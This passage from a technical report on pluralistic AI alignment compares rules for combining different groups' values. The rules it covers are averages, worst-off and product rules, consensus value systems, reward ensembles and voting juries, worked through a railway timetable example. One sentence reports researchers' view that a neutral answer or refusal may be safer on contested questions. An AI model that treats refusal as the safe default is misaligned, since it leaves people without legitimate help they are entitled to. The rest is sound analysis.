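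There are still good reasons to take a group's values seriously. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and many think that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. These reasons are moral and must be argued for separately. They also have limits, because a group's say over its own affairs doesn't obviously extend to how it treats other people.

Dissenters are a particular problem for relativism. If a society's standards determined what is right, someone who opposed slavery in a slaveholding society would have been wrong by definition. A relativist might answer that the dissenter belongs to a smaller group with its own standards, but then whether the dissenter is right depends on how one divides people into groups. If the groups are learned clusters, allowing the algorithm one more cluster could make a dissenter's view right without anyone having changed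 their mind, which would be absurd.

An average can also hide people whose values differ from their group's. The value system of the largest cluster of train passengers reproduced 86.5% of its members' choices on average. It could fit everyone about equally well, or it could reproduce 90% of the choices of nine members in ten and only 55% for the rest, barely better than a coin toss. Clustering by answers should leave fewer such people than grouping by age or nationality, because the algorithm can move them to a better-fitting cluster, but this doesn't help people whom none of the available value systems fits. Researchers could report how many members have less than some minimum share of their choices reproduced, such as 60%, and describe those people as unrepresented instead of assigning them the group's values.

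## Acting on several value systems at once

A booking site can use several value systems directly, by recommending the fast train to one passenger and the cheap one to another. The railway has to run one timetable for both passengers, so it needs a rule for combining their value systems.

### Decisions that can differ from person to person

When the option one person gets doesn't change what others get, a system can follow a separate policy for each group. The network from the firefighter and car simulations turns a cluster's value weights into a policy, and it also accepts weights that belong to no cluster. In principle, users could set their own weights, for example by moving a slider from cost towards time. This would let people correct a wrong cluster assignment, but many would probably keep the default weights, so the choice of default would still matter.

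Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways a language model could respond to disagreement, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model could set out the main positions. It could argue from a priority that the user specifies, such as access for people with limited mobility. Or it could give each answer as often as people in the city would. None of these settles what the city should do. They are also separate abilities, so a model that suits every user may still fail to represent the range of views in the population.

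Some decisions that look personal affect other people. A self-driving car could safely follow its owner's weights on comfort, but following a low weight on pedestrian safety would mostly harm others. Shirali and colleagues add that a system needs a single policy if it can't tell which type of user it is serving, and that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

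### Three rules for a decision that binds everyone

Suppose a railway must choose between timetables A, B and C. Its passengers fall into two groups, the first with 70% of them and the second with 30%, and a method has learned how each group scores the timetables.

| Timetable | First group (70%) | Second group (30%) | Weighted average | Worst-off group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 0 |
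| B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | **5** | **30** |
| C | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average picks A because, after weighting by group size, the first group's gain from A is larger than the second group's loss. The worst-off rule uses only the lowest score in each row and picks B. MaxMin-RLHF applies this rule to its clusters' reward models. Chakraborty and colleagues justify it by citing the economist Amartya Sen on the egalitarian principle of maximising the lowest utility.

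B also has the highest product of scores. The product increases with each score and, for a given average, is larger when the scores are more equal. In an example from the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

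Both egalitarian rules can be extreme. The rules would still select B even if A were worth 1,000 to the first group. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies decisions made under privacy protection, points out that a single person with zero welfare brings both measures to zero, regardless of everyone else's welfare, and gives this as a reason to start with the sum. Such sensitivity to one person is a particular problem under privacy protection, but it is also a problem when a small group's scores are poorly estimated.

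A planner can also mix the rules by giving the worst-off group's score a weight of γ and the average score a weight of 1 − γ. B then beats A once γ exceeds about 0.21, so someone who mostly favours the average but gives moderate priority to the worst-off group would choose B. Alternating between A and C each year wouldn't improve on B, because it would give each group 5 on average, while B gives them 6 and 5.

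Grid operators face a similar choice when the network can't take all the solar power that households produce. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for cutting supply, which minimise the total power lost, minimise the largest individual loss, or maximise the product of what the households may supply. They allocate the cuts differently, and only the product rule guarantees that no household loses its entire output.

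### Why the groups' scores lack a common scale

The weighted average treats one point for the first group as equal to one point for the second. Doubling the second group's scores leaves its rankings unchanged, but the average then picks B, with 7.2 against 7.0 for A. Tripling them instead makes the average pick C. The average can therefore pick any of the three timetables, depending on a scale that can't be inferred from people's rankings.

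In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap between two options' scores means that people choose between them more consistently. But consistency is a poor measure of how much people have at stake. If one group answers carefully and the other in a hurry, the careful group's scores will be further apart, and that group will have more influence on the average.

Hall and colleagues explain that different rules need different kinds of comparison between groups. The table shows which comparisons each rule needs and the effect of two changes to the second group's scores.

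| Rule | Original choice | Second group's scores doubled | 10 added to second group's scores | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A | B | A | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Worst-off group | B | B | A | Levels of welfare |
| Product | B | B | A | Neither, given an agreed benchmark |

With a benchmark, which is a fixed outcome such as having no trains at all, the product rule multiplies together the groups' gains over that outcome. Adding 10 to all of a group's scores then has no effect, because the benchmark's score also rises by 10. Doubling all of a group's scores doubles every product, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

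Hall and colleagues show that dividing each group's scores by their range to put them on a common scale lets irrelevant options affect the result. Suppose the railway adds a timetable D that the first group scores at −10 and the second at 0. The first group's range doubles, so its scores count half as much. The average now puts B ahead of A, by 0.36 to 0.35, although nobody wants D.

Scaling the value weights involves a similar choice. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales every stakeholder's weight vector to the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and averages the results. If one person cares only about the first of two values and another cares equally about both, averaging weights that sum to 1 makes the first value three times as important as the second. Averaging vectors of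 equal length makes it 2.4 times as important, because this scaling gives more total weight to people who spread their concern across values.

A shared grounding helps, since all groups' totals then come from the same scores, but it doesn't remove the problem. In the example with trains P and Q from the start of the report, suppose 65% of passengers weight speed at 0.7 and the rest, the thrifty group, weight it at 0.2. The average favours P by 0.57 to 0.54. If we double every score on low cost and adjust each group's weights so that no ranking changes, the average favours Q by 0.75 to 0.73. This happens because the weights must still sum to 1, which raises the thrifty group's totals by a larger factor than the other group's.

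The worst-off rule depends on the zero point instead. It picks Q with the original scores, but adding 1 to both trains' scores on low cost makes it pick P. Comparisons between trains could not reveal either change. A shared grounding therefore supplies a common scale only if its units and zero points have meaning outside the model and a unit of total value matters equally to every group.

### The theorem in favour of averaging

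Shirali and colleagues prove that, for scores learned from comparisons, the only well-defined target is an affine combination of the groups' scores, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$f(r_1,\dots,r_n)=a+\sum_u w_u\,r_u$$

The theorem has four main premises:

- Comparisons reveal each group's scores only up to a constant, which can differ between groups.
- The combined score of an option depends only on the groups' scores for that option.
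- The result must be the same for all sets of scores that fit the data equally well.
- The options cover a continuous range of scores, and the combining function is continuous or increasing.

Adding 10 to the second group's scores shows why the first three matter. Both versions fit the same answers. The average rises by 3 for every timetable, so its choice stays the same, but the worst-off rule and the product switch from B to A. More generally, the proof requires the difference between two options' combined scores to stay the same when any constants $c$ are added to the groups' scores:

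$$f(r'+c)-f(r+c)=\psi(r'-r)$$

ψ must therefore satisfy $\psi(x+y)=\psi(x)+\psi(y)$, and the only continuous functions that do are linear. If only the ranking mattered, an increasing function of the weighted sum, such as its exponential, would also pass the test, but it would lead to the same choices.

Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting everyone equally, because other weights need a strong justification. Averaging the scores doesn't always favour the majority. In one of their examples, 90% of people score two responses at 0.5 and 1, while the other 10% find the second response offensive and score them at 0.5 and −10. About 56% of pooled answers would favour the second response, but the first has the higher average score, 0.5 compared with −0.1.

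*The Sign Estimator* (2025) offers a different argument for adding up scores, based on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't directly cover its utilities, which describe outcomes that are certain rather than gambles.

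An egalitarian can reply that Shirali and colleagues' theorem is about what comparisons reveal and doesn't establish what is fair. If fairness depends on who is worst off, researchers should collect evidence about who that is, for example by asking which passengers could no longer get to work. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes models in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to pursue egalitarian goals. But these models score options as weighted sums of known features, which fixes everyone's zero point by assumption.

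Another way out is to measure each group's gain over a benchmark, such as the existing timetable. Taking the difference cancels the unknown constants, but it also uses the scores of a second option, which the theorem's second premise excludes. If the existing timetable scores 0 for the first group and −10 for the second, both the worst-off rule and the product pick A when applied to gains. People must still agree on the benchmark, and someone who thinks the second group was always entitled to better trains would reject this one.

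The theorem also assumes that the groups' scores differ only by constants. If each group's scale were unknown too, the average would fail the same test, as the doubling example shows. Hall and colleagues cite a result showing that, without comparable scales or a benchmark, the only rules that meet their basic conditions make one party a dictator. The theorem is a good reason not to apply the worst-off rule directly to Bradley-Terry scores, but a weaker reason to prefer averages in general. Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

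### One consensus value system

A planner can also combine the value systems themselves before scoring any options. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus that lies closest to everyone's value system. For rankings of values, they minimise

$$U_p=\left[\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,\bigl|R_i[j]-R_S[j]\bigr|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

where $R_i[j]$ is the position that person *i* gives to value *j*, $R_S[j]$ is its position in the consensus, and $w_i$ is the person's influence. The parameter *p* sets the ethical principle. At *p* = 1, which the researchers call utilitarian, the method minimises total disagreement, so each value gets its median position. At *p* = 2 it gets the average position. As *p* grows towards infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the consensus moves to the midpoint between the extremes. The researchers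 call this maximum fairness. They use the same formula separately to combine people's groundings.

They tested the method on the value rankings of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy. Raising *p* from 1 to infinity reduced the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, but increased the average gap by up to 8%.

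The egalitarian consensus contains almost no information. It puts all five values in joint third place, because for each value some residents ranked it first and others last. One resident of each kind is enough to put a value in third place, however the other 793 rank it. With *p* = 2, the consensus puts cost-effectiveness first and the protection of nature and landscape second.

In a second test, with 34 European countries, the egalitarian consensus gives religiosity a preference of 0.58 over permissiveness, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. Country size has no effect on this result, because the weights $w_i$ drop out of the formula as *p* approaches infinity.

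The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" also mean something different here than in the timetable example. Lera-Leri and colleagues measure how far the consensus is from people's priorities, whereas the earlier rules measure how well each option serves people. A consensus close to everyone's priorities can still lead to an option that serves one group badly, as the averaged weights did for trains P and Q.

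### Keeping several models that match the split of opinion

Other researchers keep several models instead of a single consensus. In their 2025 paper on pairwise calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues learn an ensemble of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to 1. The share of the ensemble that prefers response *y* to *y′* is

$$\hat p(y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\right]$$

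where the bracket counts as 1 if function *j* prefers *y* and 0 otherwise. This share should match the split among annotators. The researchers prove that an average squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε functions, however many annotators there are.

Training requires several votes on each comparison but no record of who cast them. The first model learns to predict the vote shares. Each later model is trained mainly to reduce the remaining errors, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one response, a model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.09. Giving that model a weight of 0.7 and adding a second model that picks the other response, with a weight of 0.3, reduces the error to zero.

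On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one side could. Gains levelled off at around six models. Beating such a single model is fairly easy, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split, by scoring the more popular response 0.85 higher. The ensemble's main advantage is that some members score the minority's choice higher, so developers can train a separate language model on each member. The members ranked new responses differently, but none of them necessarily matches a real group.

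Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users the different models' answers side by side, letting users choose a model, or picking one at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection works well for tasks such as story writing, where variety is useful. For the timetable, it would pick A 70% of the time and C 30%, giving the groups expected scores of 7 and 3. It would never pick B, which is nobody's first choice, and the second group would be worse off than under B. The researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer for highly contested questions.

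### A jury of learned models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, published by Rachel Freedman in May 2026, uses a vote to reach a single answer. The method starts with shared reward functions and personal weights, much as LoRe does. It then works in three steps:

1. A language model proposes a varied set of answers.
2. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
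3. As values change, new participants answer some of the original questions. The method fits only their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only each juror's ranking, which doesn't change when all of that juror's scores are multiplied by the same positive number. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel. A jury with the same mix of groups as the railway's passengers would choose A under any of the four voting rules Freedman tests, even if B scored 9.9 for both groups.

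Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with invented weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Juries of 30 chose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Reward models fitted to 20 comparisons per juror ranked 86–91% of answer pairs in the same order as the juror's true weights.

When all jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When juries were drawn equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules most often chose the answer that the sixteenth-century jury preferred, and the other two most often chose the one that the twentieth-century jury preferred. So the choice of voting rule may matter most when people disagree most. But Freedman acknowledges that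 this is a demonstration with three questions and invented values.

Freedman also proves that if a jury contains people recruited over the last ω periods, and the population's values move by at most δ per period, the jury's lag behind the population adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to its error. A jury recruited over five periods is therefore at most 2δ out of date on average. A shorter recruitment window reduces this lag but leaves fewer jurors, which increases sampling error.

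The proof describes each person by the weights that fit best within the original reward functions, so it leaves out concerns that those functions can't express. If nobody's answers varied with animal welfare when the functions were learned, new weights couldn't represent a later generation that cares about it. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because it was designed so that all three centuries shared the same six concerns.

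### Who gains when groups are split or merged

All of these results depend on where researchers draw the lines between groups. Dividing a group into two identical halves can change the average if each group counts equally, but not if each person does. When the two groups of passengers have equal weight, B wins by 5.5 to 5.0. If researchers divide the larger group into two identical clusters, A wins by 6.7 to 5.7, because the majority now has two-thirds of the weight.

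The European test shows the same effect with real data. At *p* = 1, the consensus narrowly favours religiosity (0.504) when every country has equal influence, and permissiveness (0.556) when influence depends on population. Freedman's mixed juries also reserve the same number of seats for each century, so dividing the sixteenth century into two periods would give its people half the seats instead of a third.

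The worst-off rule has a different weakness in that its result depends on how researchers group people. Suppose the second group's score of 5 for timetable B is an average of 8 for two thirds of its members and −1 for the rest. If researchers treat these people as one group, the rule picks B. If they split the group in two, B has the lowest minimum score of the three timetables, so the rule rejects it. The split protects the 10% of passengers whose low score the average had hidden.

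The worst-off rule gives the same power to clusters that don't reflect real differences. Hard assignment can create distinct-looking groups out of random answers, and such a group could then block an option. In the Swiss rail study, the 38 passengers in the cost cluster could also have blocked one. Before using the worst-off rule, a railway should check whether each cluster's preferences hold up on new answers from its members, and whether the chosen timetable changes with two or four clusters instead of three.
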